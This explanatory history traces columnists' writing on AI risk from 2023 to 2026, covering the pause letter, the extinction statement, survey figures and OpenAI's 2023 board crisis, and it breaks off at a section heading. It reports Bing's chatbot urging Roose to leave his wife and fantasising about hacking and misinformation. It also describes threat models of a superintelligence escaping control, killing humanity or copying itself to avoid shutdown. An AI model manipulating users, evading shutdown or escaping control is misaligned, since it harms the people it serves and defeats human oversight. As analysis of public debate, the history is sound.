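# How newspaper columnists' writing about AI risk changed, 2023–2026

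## Who the columnists are and what they disagreed about

Columnists at American newspapers and magazines began writing seriously about artificial intelligence after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in ordinary language, in November 2022. Their main argument changed several times over the next four years. In 2023 many of them wrote about the chance that AI would destroy humanity. Later they turned to economic growth, rivalry with China, an unprepared government and the possibility that the technology would disappoint. In September 2026 they returned to the risk of extinction.

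The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein wrote about AI for most of this period. On March 19, 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, he devoted a podcast episode, *My View on A.I.*, to his own opinions. He warned in the episode notes that change would soon accelerate "to a rate that is far faster than is safe for society". On March 4, 2025, he introduced *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an interview with Ben Buchanan, formerly the top AI adviser in Joe Biden's White House. Klein wrote in the notes that people in AI laboratories and in government had been calling him to say that machines able to outdo people at almost any mental task were a couple of years away. He wrote, "This is coming during President Trump's term, they tell me. We're not ready."

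In 2023 Klein was alarmed by the speed of the technology. By 2025 he had more or less accepted that speed, and was alarmed instead by the state of the government that would have to deal with the technology.

### Columns, guest essays and editorials

American newspapers print several kinds of opinion that readers mix up. An unsigned editorial gives the view of the newspaper as an institution. A column is written by one person with a regular signed slot. Some columnists are on a paper's staff, and some also sell their work to other papers through syndication, according to William McKenzie in *Journalism Explainer*. A guest essay is a signed opinion piece by someone without a regular slot. The older name is op-ed, for the page opposite the editorials. The New York Times coined that term and dropped it in 2021, when its opinion editor, Kathleen Kingsbury, called it "clubby newspaper jargon",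 according to TheWrap's *NY Times Rebrands 'Op-Eds' as 'Guest Essays'*.

Columnists matter most for a history of changing arguments because they write repeatedly, so their earlier and later pieces can be compared. A guest essayist usually appears only once. In September 2026, for example, the Bangor Daily News in Maine ran *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* under the label "Opinion Contributor". The piece opposed the idea of an AI race, but it doesn't show whether anyone had changed their mind.

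Columns in the news section are harder to classify. Rodrigo Zamith's textbook chapter *Opinion-Based Journalism* describes columnists with a fixed beat, such as film or sport, and technology is another such beat. These columnists report the news and also give their opinions. Printed papers used to make the difference visible, often with a photograph of the columnist, but those cues are harder to see online, according to The Spokesman-Review's *There's a lot of difference between a news story, an editorial*. Kingsbury drew a sharper line in an interview quoted by Poynter (2021), saying that the job of the news pages is "showing the world as it is" and that of the opinion pages is telling readers how the world can and perhaps should be.

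Kevin Roose worked on the news side of the Times. His column, The Shift, covered technology, business and culture, and a newsroom manager, in a memo that appears in Roush (2026), *NY Times hires editor for tech news show "Hard Fork"*, called the podcast Roose hosted with Casey Newton "our tech news show". But in March 2025 Roose wrote that "what's happening in AI right now is bigger than most people understand", a judgment he wanted readers to act on. He counts as a columnist here because he argued in a signed column, though he worked under newsroom rules that did not bind Klein.

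Klein's podcast counts because the Times's opinion department makes it. His show and his column also overlap. In his 2023 commentary, he referred listeners to his column from the same month. He opened the 2025 episode with a monologue about what his sources were telling him, and the technology critic Max Read quoted it as "his column this week".

### The writers who recur

- Ezra Klein, Times opinion columnist and host of The Ezra Klein Show, had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area some years before ChatGPT and interviewed many of the people building these systems.
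- Kevin Roose was a Times columnist from 2017, as Roush (2026), in *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*, records, and left in August 2026; he now writes for The Atlantic.
- Thomas Friedman, the Times's foreign affairs columnist, greeted GPT-4 on March 21, 2023, with a column titled "Our Promethean Moment", which Jacobin's *ChatGPT Will Never Replace Thomas Friedman* (2023) mocked at length.
- Ross Douthat is a conservative Times columnist who writes often about religion.
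- Maureen Dowd, a Times columnist on politics and culture, was interviewing Elon Musk about the dangers of AI as early as 2017.
- David Wallace-Wells, a Times opinion writer, made his name with a book on climate change, *The Uninhabitable Earth*.
- Peggy Noonan writes a weekly column for The Wall Street Journal and once wrote speeches for Ronald Reagan.
- Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University who has written columns for Bloomberg and The Free Press and hosts an interview podcast.
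- Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, writes for The New Yorker on technology and work.
- Joshua Rothman writes about ideas for The New Yorker, and in spring 2025 urged people outside the technology industry to join the argument about AI.

The columns discussed below are not a random sample. Six of the ten writers worked for one newspaper, and all ten returned to AI repeatedly, which people who think it unimportant seldom do. Read complained in a *Q&A* with the Columbia Journalism Review (2025) that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest papers were "unquestionably non-skeptics" and that the Times had been a large driver of the latest enthusiasm. He may have overstated this, but percentages calculated from such a group would mean very little.

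The columnists also read each other. Klein put Douthat's column "The Return of the Magicians" on the reading list for a March 2023 episode. In February 2026, a columnist at The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), writing about layoffs, referred readers to one of Roose's podcasts for an explanation of AI and the labor market. So when five columnists make the same argument in a month, they may not have reached it independently.

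### Three terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do almost any cognitive task a person can do, which is close to the definition Buchanan gave on Klein's show. Klein's definition required the system to *beat* humans at almost any such task, so a machine could meet Buchanan's definition well before it met Klein's.

Read would like to drop the term "AGI." "I don't think it means anything," he told CJR. He argued that no widely accepted definition includes something measurable, and that people picture a single moment, like a monster waking, whereas AI systems spread into business and politics bit by bit. He also thought the term served the companies, because it helped them raise money and because OpenAI's contract at the time let it break with Microsoft once OpenAI's board declared that AGI had arrived. He conceded to Klein and Roose that people in the industry do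 talk this way. His objection is strongest against forecasts with dates, because a columnist who expects AGI within three years has told readers little unless they know what would count as AGI. It is weaker against the general claim that large changes are close, which can be true whatever people call them.

Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at almost all cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers and users intend. People who warn of extinction usually argue that a system much more capable than its makers, pursuing something they did not intend, could act against them, and they might be unable to stop it. Critics can deny that such capable systems are coming, or accept that they are and expect alignment work to succeed.

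### Five framings

A framing is a writer's view of what the main problem with AI is, who is responsible for it and what should be done. Five framings cover most of the columns. The sample sentences are invented.

- A writer who uses the extinction framing presents AI chiefly as a technology that could kill or permanently disempower humanity. "No company has the right to build a machine that might be the last thing people ever make."
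- In the race framing AI is chiefly a contest between the United States and China. "Every month Washington spends on safety hearings is a month Beijing spends on chips."
- The abundance framing treats AI chiefly as a source of growth, science and cheaper goods that policy should speed up. "The cure for your mother's cancer may be waiting on a permit for a data center."
- In the readiness framing AI is chiefly a large change arriving soon for which government is unprepared. "The Labor Department has no plan for the year when software can do most office work."
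- A writer who uses the doubt framing presents AI chiefly as overpromised, slowing down or financed by a bubble. "Investors have paid for a revolution and received a better autocomplete."

Four of the five share the premise that AI will soon be very powerful, and their users disagree about what follows. Doubters reject it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did so in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, his reply to Klein's 2025 episode. He agreed with Klein that AGI would matter a great deal when it came, but he saw "almost zero chance" of its coming in two or three years. He thought policies built on that timetable, such as heavy spending on infrastructure, could turn out to be expensive mistakes.

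Other critics questioned the motives behind particular ways of describing AI. The research group AI Now Institute argued that talk of a race to AGI gives governments an excuse not to act while existing systems do harm. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objected to technology leaders who describe superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Neither argument settles whether the technology is dangerous, since a forecast can be correct even if it benefits the people who make it.

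Writers also combine framings, sometimes within days. On March 7, 2025, three days after the Buchanan episode came out, Klein recorded *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025) for Conversations with Tyler. He and Cowen discussed *Abundance*, the book Klein had written with Derek Thompson, and how the federal government might prepare for AGI. A reader can support the book's whole agenda, which covers housing, infrastructure, clean energy and innovation, without wanting AI to go faster.

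### Changed minds and changed writers

Opinion pages can change because the same writer shifts emphasis or because editors give the space to different writers. Showing that a writer changed their mind requires comparing their work over time.

Marcus thought Klein had changed his mind about AI. Two years earlier, he recalled, Klein had described much of what chatbots write as "surprisingly hollow", but "the new Ezra is far less skeptical." That is fair about Klein's view of the quality of chatbots' output but misleading about his view of the danger, because he was already warning about unsafe speed in March 2023. Another of his episodes that month, "Freaked Out? We Really Can Prepare for A.I.", had a reading list that included an article on AI as a threat to humanity and an essay on slowing AI down. Later that year he discussed strategies for regulating AI on the podcast of the careers charity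 80,000 Hours. Klein had discussed preparation from the start, and by 2025 he had added a date and made government central to his argument.

Roose left the Times without changing his position on AI. When he announced his departure in June 2026, in *Leaving The Times*, he said that he and Newton wanted to start a media company "that takes AI progress seriously". He then became a contributing writer at The Atlantic, and he and Newton now make their new podcast, Machine Gods, with NPR. A count of Times columns would show fewer urgent ones by Roose after August 2026, though he had not become any calmer. Guest essays can distort a count in the same way, since an editor who commissions three in a month changes the tone of a page even if no staff columnist's views have changed.

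### The periods

The dates below show when each framing was most prominent, though every framing had some users in every period. The evidence for this outline is uneven. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) described a long lull in talk of extinction, as the public moved on from the warnings of 2023 to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. By October, WFDD's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) was telling public radio listeners that the world seemed to be "waking up" to warnings of rogue AI. In November, the introduction to WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* listed human extinction among the fears that people had discussed constantly that year. Both radio items are short introductions to segments with Roose, the first about his new book on the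 race to build AGI and the second about the year in AI. They are good evidence of a mood, but give little indication of how widely it was shared.

- March 2023 to summer 2024: extinction warnings, from an open letter asking for a pause to the fight over a California safety bill.
- Late 2024 to January 2025: abundance, and the race with China.
- February to June 2025: Washington turns from safety to dominance, and columnists ask whether government is ready for AGI.
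- August to December 2025: doubts about progress after OpenAI's GPT-5, and talk of a bubble.
- January to August 2026: urgency returns, with coding agents and jobs.
- September to December 2026: extinction warnings return.

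## Spring and summer 2023: the pause letter and the extinction statement

ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January 2023, according to Murray (2023), but the program that first frightened many American columnists was the chatbot Microsoft was testing in its search engine, Bing. On February 14 Kevin Roose talked with it for two hours and asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that a person keeps hidden. Its replies included fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation, a declaration of love for Roose, and advice to leave his wife. Roose had thought that false statements were the main problem with such programs, but he now worried that the programs would learn to talk people into harmful acts and might one day carry out dangerous acts themselves. In *A Six-Month AI Pause?*, Noonan called Roose's column about the conversation the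 breakthrough moment in anxiety about AI.

The transcript was weak evidence of danger, because Roose had steered the conversation toward forbidden subjects and a program trained on the internet has many stories about captive machines to imitate. It was better evidence that Microsoft had released a product to the public without knowing how it would behave. Within days the company shortened the conversations it allowed.

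### The letter, Hinton and the statement

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, and Microsoft disclosed the same day that Bing's chatbot, which had unsettled Roose, had been running on it. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called for all AI laboratories to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer, and governments should impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent audits, under which new systems would have to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on existing systems could continue.

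The institute also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Congress probably could not have passed half of these measures in six months. The reasons in the letter included propaganda, lost jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might replace people and the loss of control over civilization, but the main text does not use the word "extinction".

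The letter is dated March 22 and reached the news on March 28. More than 1,000 people had signed by the end of that week, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and the total eventually passed 31,000. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, signed on March 29, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the Quebec institute he directed. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter that week, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), had an item on the relevance of the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, in which Manhattan Project scientists argued in 1945 against using the atomic bomb on Japan without warning.

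No leading laboratory announced a pause. Fortune (2023) reported that by September Musk had started his own AI company, xAI, partly, he said, to prevent human extinction. This fits the letter's claim that developers were in a race none of them could control, though it is also easy to read as bad faith.

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist often called the godfather of AI, was still at Google and did not sign the letter. But he told CBS News that March that he had once expected this stage of AI to be 20 or 50 years away. When the interviewer asked whether AI could wipe out humanity, he gave an answer that Noonan quoted: "It's not inconceivable, that's all I'll say." On May 1 The New York Times reported that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Unlike the letter, his departure gave columnists a founder of the field with no company to promote. He later put the chance of extinction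 at 10 to 20 percent, a figure that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) repeated when such warnings returned in September 2026.

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three executives had signed the March letter, probably because it would have stopped their next training runs, while the statement committed them to nothing. An AI professor complained in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* that the statement's wording was bound to create alarm and that its drafters should have been more specific. The criticism was fair, though the statement's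 brevity also let people sign who agreed on little else.

In about nine weeks, then, the most prominent public warning had lost its policy demand and gained the word "extinction".

### What the columnists argued

Ezra Klein's early concern was advertising rather than extinction. In a February 26 column, "The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About", he responded to Roose's piece by asking whom chatbots would serve. He thought companies would tune them to persuade people on behalf of advertisers. On March 12 he published "This Changes Everything", which is much darker.

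Klein argued that AI was improving faster than institutions could adapt. He also stressed that nobody understood the systems, since a printout of everything a network does between question and answer would run to billions of arithmetic operations, which no one could read as an explanation. He wrote that the people building the technology were afraid of it. When he asked them why they continued, many said they felt a responsibility to bring this new form of intelligence into the world. Klein compared them to people casting spells to summon something without knowing what would come. He concluded that society had to either adapt much faster or make a collective, enforceable decision to slow the technology down, and that even both might not be enough.

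The builders' fear is the weakest part of this case. People who say their own product might kill everyone are speaking partly against their own interest, but they are also advertising the product's power. In an April blog post announcing her latest article, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of technology coverage, accused the mass media of promoting "AI Panic Marketing" (Weiss-Blatt, 2023). Her list of promoted "doomers" included both Altman and people who wanted to shut his company down, which weakens the idea of a common marketing plan.

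Thomas Friedman's column of March 21 had a different tone. In the version reprinted by the Minneapolis Star Tribune, *I just saw AI magic, and it's the future*, Friedman (2023) described how Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, showed him GPT-4. The program summarized a museum's mission in several languages, then as a Shakespearean sonnet, then as a poem whose lines began with successive letters of the alphabet. Friedman could barely sleep afterward. He compared the moment to the printing press and the scientific revolution and called it "Promethean", meaning that people would have to change everything at once instead of one thing at a time.

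Much of what he expected was good. His main example was AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Decades of laboratory work had yielded about 194,000 structures, and in 2022 AlphaFold's database grew to more than 200 million predicted ones. He worried about how AI would be governed, because states had developed nuclear energy and built controls around it, while private companies were developing AI for profit. He proposed "complex adaptive coalitions" of business, government, educators, rival powers and moral philosophers, but did not say who would convene one or what it could forbid. His evidence for a turning point in civilization was one demonstration by a man whose former employer was OpenAI's main backer. Still, columnists would spend much of 2025 on his question, "Are we ready?"

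Noonan thought the letter's six-month pause was far too short. She called for a pause of a few years and a "World Congress" to discuss what to do. She argued that "AI will be as benign or malignant as its creators," and that the people who would write its moral rules were the ones who had built the internet companies. She went through the records of Meta and Google. Meta had known that Instagram harmed some teenage girls and had changed almost nothing. Google faced accusations of monopoly, of misleading advertisers and of spying on employees.

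This is a strong argument for outside control, and it does not depend on any view about superintelligence. But it is hard to reconcile with her other premise, that the makers did not understand their systems and that the technology's complexity "defeats control". If that is right, better people at Meta and Google would not be enough. She also did not explain what a pause of a few years would change. A pause helps with the technical problem only if researchers make progress during it, and with the problem of the makers' character only if somebody else gets the power to decide.

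Two guest essays were more radical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in TIME on March 29 that he had not signed the letter because it asked for too little. He expected that building an AI much smarter than people under present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. He argued that nobody knows how to make such a system care about human beings, and that a system that does not care will use the world for its own ends. It would not stay inside computers, he wrote, since laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences. Researchers could not learn from a failed attempt, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. He therefore wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments, and he wanted states to be willing to bomb a data center that broke it.

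Critics often quoted Yudkowsky's line about destroying a rogue datacenter by airstrike, but it follows from what he believed. His claim that there would be no second attempt is more open to dispute, because it holds only if a system becomes overwhelmingly capable before smaller failures have warned anyone. If abilities grow in visible stages, an indefinite ban looks much less necessary.

Ian Hogarth, who had invested in dozens of AI companies, including Anthropic, made a more moderate case in the Financial Times on April 13, in "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He argued that laboratories were spending heavily on capability and little on alignment, without democratic consent. He proposed an "Island", a single secure, isolated facility where governments would let researchers work on the most powerful systems, while banning such work elsewhere. Only systems that had proved safe would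 leave it. Hogarth's investments could have biased him for or against such limits, since a ban on newcomers might suit an investor in the leading companies. In June the British government put him in charge of its new AI taskforce, which gave him a chance to act on his argument.

Klein meanwhile moved from expressing alarm to discussing regulation. His April 16 column, "The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them", reported that many people in the industry wanted regulation even if it slowed them down. He compared the plans of the White House, the European Union and China, and found that the European approach, which sets rules according to what a system is for, fit badly with models that people can use for almost anything. His own priorities were interpretability (the ability to see why a system does what it does), security, outside evaluations, liability and limits on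 how human a chatbot may seem. He wrote that he would not want engineers to build a nuclear reactor if they could not tell whether it was about to blow up, but he was not sure whether AI was like that reactor.

That summer, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he did not think a demand to pause because AI might kill everybody could win politically. He thought a requirement that companies meet a standard before releasing a product could succeed, because governments constantly impose such requirements. He admitted that a strict enough demand for interpretability would rule out the leading systems, since nobody knew how to meet it. Such a demand would in effect be a pause. On liability, he gave the example of a microwave oven, whose maker is not responsible if someone hits another person with it but is responsible if it explodes when a child presses all the buttons.

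Klein was more doubtful about audits. He had talked to auditors and was far from convinced that they understood the models well enough, and he feared that companies would use a passed audit as cover. When the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether that was alarming in itself, Klein agreed that it was. He said that if capabilities rose very fast, there were probably few good policies left, because policy lags behind. His program of standards and institutions therefore depended on moderate progress, and he was waiting to see how big the next jump would be.

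### The 10 percent figure

Writers that spring repeatedly reported that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would destroy humanity. The figure came from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which AI Impacts, a small research group, ran from June to August 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some of them partial, a response rate of 17 percent.

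The group asked about catastrophe in three ways. The general question asked people to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for that outcome was 5 percent, but a very worried minority raised the average to 14 percent. About 48 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent, and 25 percent gave it zero.

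AI Impacts asked some of the respondents more specific questions. One random group estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and gave a median of 5 percent. Another group estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would have that result, and gave a median of 10 percent. The second estimate should not be higher, because losing control is only one way in which AI could cause that result. AI Impacts suggested that the random groups may have differed, or that a specific story may have seemed more probable because people could picture it. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* adds that the middle of the responses fell close to the boundary between 5 and 10 percent, so a few answers could move the median.

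In "This Changes Everything", Klein quoted the control question and correctly gave its median answer of 10 percent. He did not mention that the median for the broader question was 5 percent. Giving the range of 5 to 10 percent would have been more accurate, though less memorable.

A guest essay in the Times on March 24 described the survey even less accurately. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote it with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, and Fortune (2023) covered it the same day. They wrote that half of more than 700 academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies saw a 10 percent or greater chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems. But AI Impacts had contacted conference authors regardless of employer, and most of the 700 had not received either of the two questions that asked directly about this risk.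 The 10 percent figure matches the responses to the question about losing control, while the essay's wording is closer to the other question, which had a median answer of 5 percent.

The essay compared the situation to boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it expected a one-in-ten chance of a crash. Aircraft engineers have crash records and test data, whereas the people AI Impacts surveyed were guessing about machines that did not exist. A columnist at Stuff (2023), a South African technology magazine, still repeated the figure and the plane comparison in April.

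For her Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Weiss-Blatt went through the raw data and found that 149 people had answered the broad extinction question and 162 the one about control. Citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, she noted that only 81 people had put the probability at 10 percent or more. She called the claim about half of researchers false and said the Times should correct it. She also objected to the funders, since AI Impacts had financial sponsorship from Yudkowsky's institute and earlier support from the Future of Life Institute.

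This criticism is only partly right. Eighty-one is half of 162, and a random sample of 162 has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so the small number does not discredit the result. The 83 percent who did not reply are a better reason for caution. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she had ignored her invitation to the next round, and that she suspected people keen to have their voices heard were more likely to answer. Yet even if every researcher who ignored the 2022 invitation thought there was no danger, about 8 percent of those invited would still have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more.

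Later evidence favors the surveyors and suggests that activists filling in forms did not produce the 5 percent median. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitations did not mention risk, and that in 2023 the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 researchers took part in 2023 and that between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

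Such people may not know what they are estimating. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and Grace and colleagues themselves warn that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting. Their results are good evidence that worry was common among researchers, but poor evidence that the true probability is 5 or 10 percent.

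Columnists started quoting AI researchers' fears in the spring of 2023, but those fears were not new. The median for an extremely bad outcome had also been 5 percent in 2016. AI Impacts' list of those who cited the survey includes The Economist, Vox, Noah Feldman in Bloomberg and David Wallace-Wells, who returned to the number in 2025, when the mood was more doubtful.

### The replies

Tyler Cowen responded to the alarm about AI on his blog, Marginal Revolution, on March 27, the day before the pause letter reached the news. He argued that people alive today have lived through an unusually calm stretch of history and mistake it for normal. Nobody who saw the first printing presses could have predicted their effects, he argued, and nobody can predict AI's either. He advised going ahead because he considered extinction one remote possibility among many and thought stopping had its own dangers,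 since China would carry on.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that Cowen had moved from "we cannot know" to "it will probably be fine". Alexander was right that total uncertainty is no reason for calm, but this does not refute Cowen's point about China, since a pause by American companies would have done little good if others had caught up during it.

Opponents of the letter made several more arguments. In *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Bailey (2023) wrote that people advance through trial and error and would do so with AI. In June, Reason (2023) recalled failed prophecies, such as a forecast by the head of the Smithsonian that 75 percent of animal species would be extinct before 2000. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole, in *Stop the AI Pause*, pointed out that the Soviet Union had ignored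 a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with developing them.

Trial and error works when people survive the errors, and Yudkowsky denied that they would. The list of failed prophecies shows that alarm is often wrong, but nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of human extinction. The Soviet example is the most damaging, because that treaty had no inspection system and the letter's signers asked for a verifiable pause without saying how anyone would verify it.

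The linguist Noam Chomsky disputed that these systems think at all. His guest essay "The False Promise of ChatGPT", written with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, ran in the Times on March 8, before GPT-4 and the letter. They argued that a human mind works with small amounts of information, looks for explanations, and can say both what is the case and what could not be. A chatbot, in their view, matches patterns in enormous quantities of text and would learn an impossible language as readily as a possible one. A reader commenting on Alexander's post took this view further, writing that until we understand how the human mind works, "we can forget about AGI".

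Even if Chomsky was right about minds, the systems could still have been dangerous. AI Impacts showed its survey respondents a passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that the concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". About 58 percent of those who answered thought his argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. A chess program can win without understanding chess as a grandmaster does. Chomsky's argument would count against extinction warnings only if it showed that pattern-matching cannot become dangerously competent. The essay gave examples of what chatbots got wrong that month, which are weaker evidence.

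The objection with the most support among people who study AI's effects was that talk of extinction distracts from harm already under way. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two coauthors made it on March 31, replying that the pause letter's signers were worrying about imaginary minds while companies exploited workers, took data without permission and concentrated power. The letter's first reference was their own 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Weiss-Blatt's list of neglected problems included deepfakes, bias and cybersecurity. Klein told Wiblin that the two camps disagreed about what kind of thing AI was, more than about how to rank the same problems. People worried about present harms thought that talk of superintelligence brought hype and money to a few companies, while the other camp thought bias was a small problem compared with everyone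 dying.

The objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is only partly true of the writers of 2023. The pause letter also covered watermarking, liability and jobs, and the researchers who gave extinction a real chance in the 2023 survey mostly thought misinformation and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. Klein wrote about advertising in February and extinction in March. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found little evidence that such talk distracts readers. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about bias or misinformation.

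Those experiments cannot show what happened to legislators' attention, which is much scarcer. In the summer of 2023, it seemed to Klein that both camps were losing in Congress. The policymakers he listened to were more afraid of slowing innovation than of letting it go too fast, and with no major new model since GPT-4, people were already moving on to other topics.

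## November 2023 to June 2024: OpenAI's board crisis and the safety departures

The signers of the pause letter had called on AI companies to pause voluntarily, and none did. OpenAI's board was unusual because it could order a halt even if investors objected. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he was back and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. Over the next seven months, columnists wrote less about what a superintelligent machine might do and more about who could stop a company from building one.

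### A board without shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Larger models needed more computing power than donors would pay for, so the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, which it controlled, to raise money from investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes the terms for those investors, who included Microsoft. They agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in, and they would get nothing from licenses for AGI, which OpenAI defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. On its website, OpenAI advised them to think of their investment as something like a donation.

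OpenAI's directors owed their duties to the purposes of the charity, whereas directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to shareholders, who can sue them or vote them out. As a rule, only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue over duties to a charity. Four of the six directors could therefore fire Altman without consulting Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI.

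The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine joked about what would happen if OpenAI's structure worked as written, in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. Under terms the investors had accepted, the directors would write them a check for their capped return, say "bye" and go back to benefiting humanity. Eventually nobody would need any Microsoft products and capitalism would end.

The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave no details. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted to remove him along with three outside directors: Helen Toner of Georgetown University, the robotics engineer Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who followed him. By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of the staff had signed a letter threatening to quit, according to Platformer's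 *OpenAI's alignment problem*, by Roose's podcast partner Casey Newton. Sutskever changed sides and said he regretted his part. Altman returned under a new board of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

### Roose and Klein on who won

Kevin Roose's column "A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now" appeared on November 22. He described a fight between what he called Team Capitalism, which saw AI as a profitable tool in the tradition of the steam engine and electricity, and Team Leviathan, which saw it as closer to an alien life form that people must restrain before it kills them all. He wrote that Team Leviathan had lost.

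The labels sort people badly. Altman had signed the extinction statement in May, and Rob Wiblin pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Altman had been writing about superintelligence as a possible cause of human extinction in 2016, years before OpenAI had much to sell. The winners were also not mainly investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI had protected its board from shareholders but left it exposed to "superstakeholders", people and firms that hold a large stake in future profits without having the usual role of shareholders. The employees owned equity, were about to sell some of it at a valuation near $90 billion, and could easily find work elsewhere. Microsoft supplied the computers and had negotiated rights to OpenAI's source code and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

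Ezra Klein's column "The Unsettling Lesson of the OpenAI Mess" opens with an old fear from science fiction, that a machine's makers will try to unplug it and find that it has already copied itself elsewhere. Klein thought OpenAI had turned out to be such a machine. The nonprofit board was supposed to be able to shut the company down, but, he wrote, "there is no off button." The for-profit company had shown that it could re-form at Microsoft. Even if it had not, Google, Meta, Anthropic and others were building similar models for similar reasons. Klein did not know whether the directors had been right to fire Altman, and they had made no public case for it. He concluded that making AI serve humanity was a job for governments, and that President Biden's October 30 executive order on AI might matter more than the events at OpenAI.

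This was a better argument than Roose's, partly because it holds whatever the board's reasons were. Klein overstated one part of it. The directors could have refused to bargain and let the staff leave. OpenAI had also chosen to give Microsoft rights to its code, and a laboratory without such a deal would be easier to stop. But the point about rivals holds despite both objections, and it had been a problem for the pause letter too. His remedy was fragile, since an executive order lasts only as long as a president wants it to.

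Other writers agreed that money had won. Ed Zitron, a critic of the technology industry, wrote in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* that the nonprofit board now answered entirely to Altman, and that Altman answered to the financiers who had reinstated him. In Project Syndicate's *In AI, Capital Wins Again*, Katharina Pistor called the outcome neither new nor surprising, because capital usually wins when people disagree about the future of an innovative product. Skeet (2023), in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*, defended the decision while conceding much of the criticism of how the directors had made it. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), wrote that the drama "came from trying to slow down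 AI, and instead it will accelerate it".

On the same 80,000 Hours episode, Nathan Labenz, who had tested GPT-4 before its release, drew a different lesson from the crisis than Klein's column did. He thought the employees had shown that they held the power, because Altman could not force them to build something if enough of them refused. Labenz had been telling them, "You are now the last check." This was optimistic, since the employees had just used their power to bring Altman back. The next events at OpenAI partly tested his view.

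### Blaming the effective altruists

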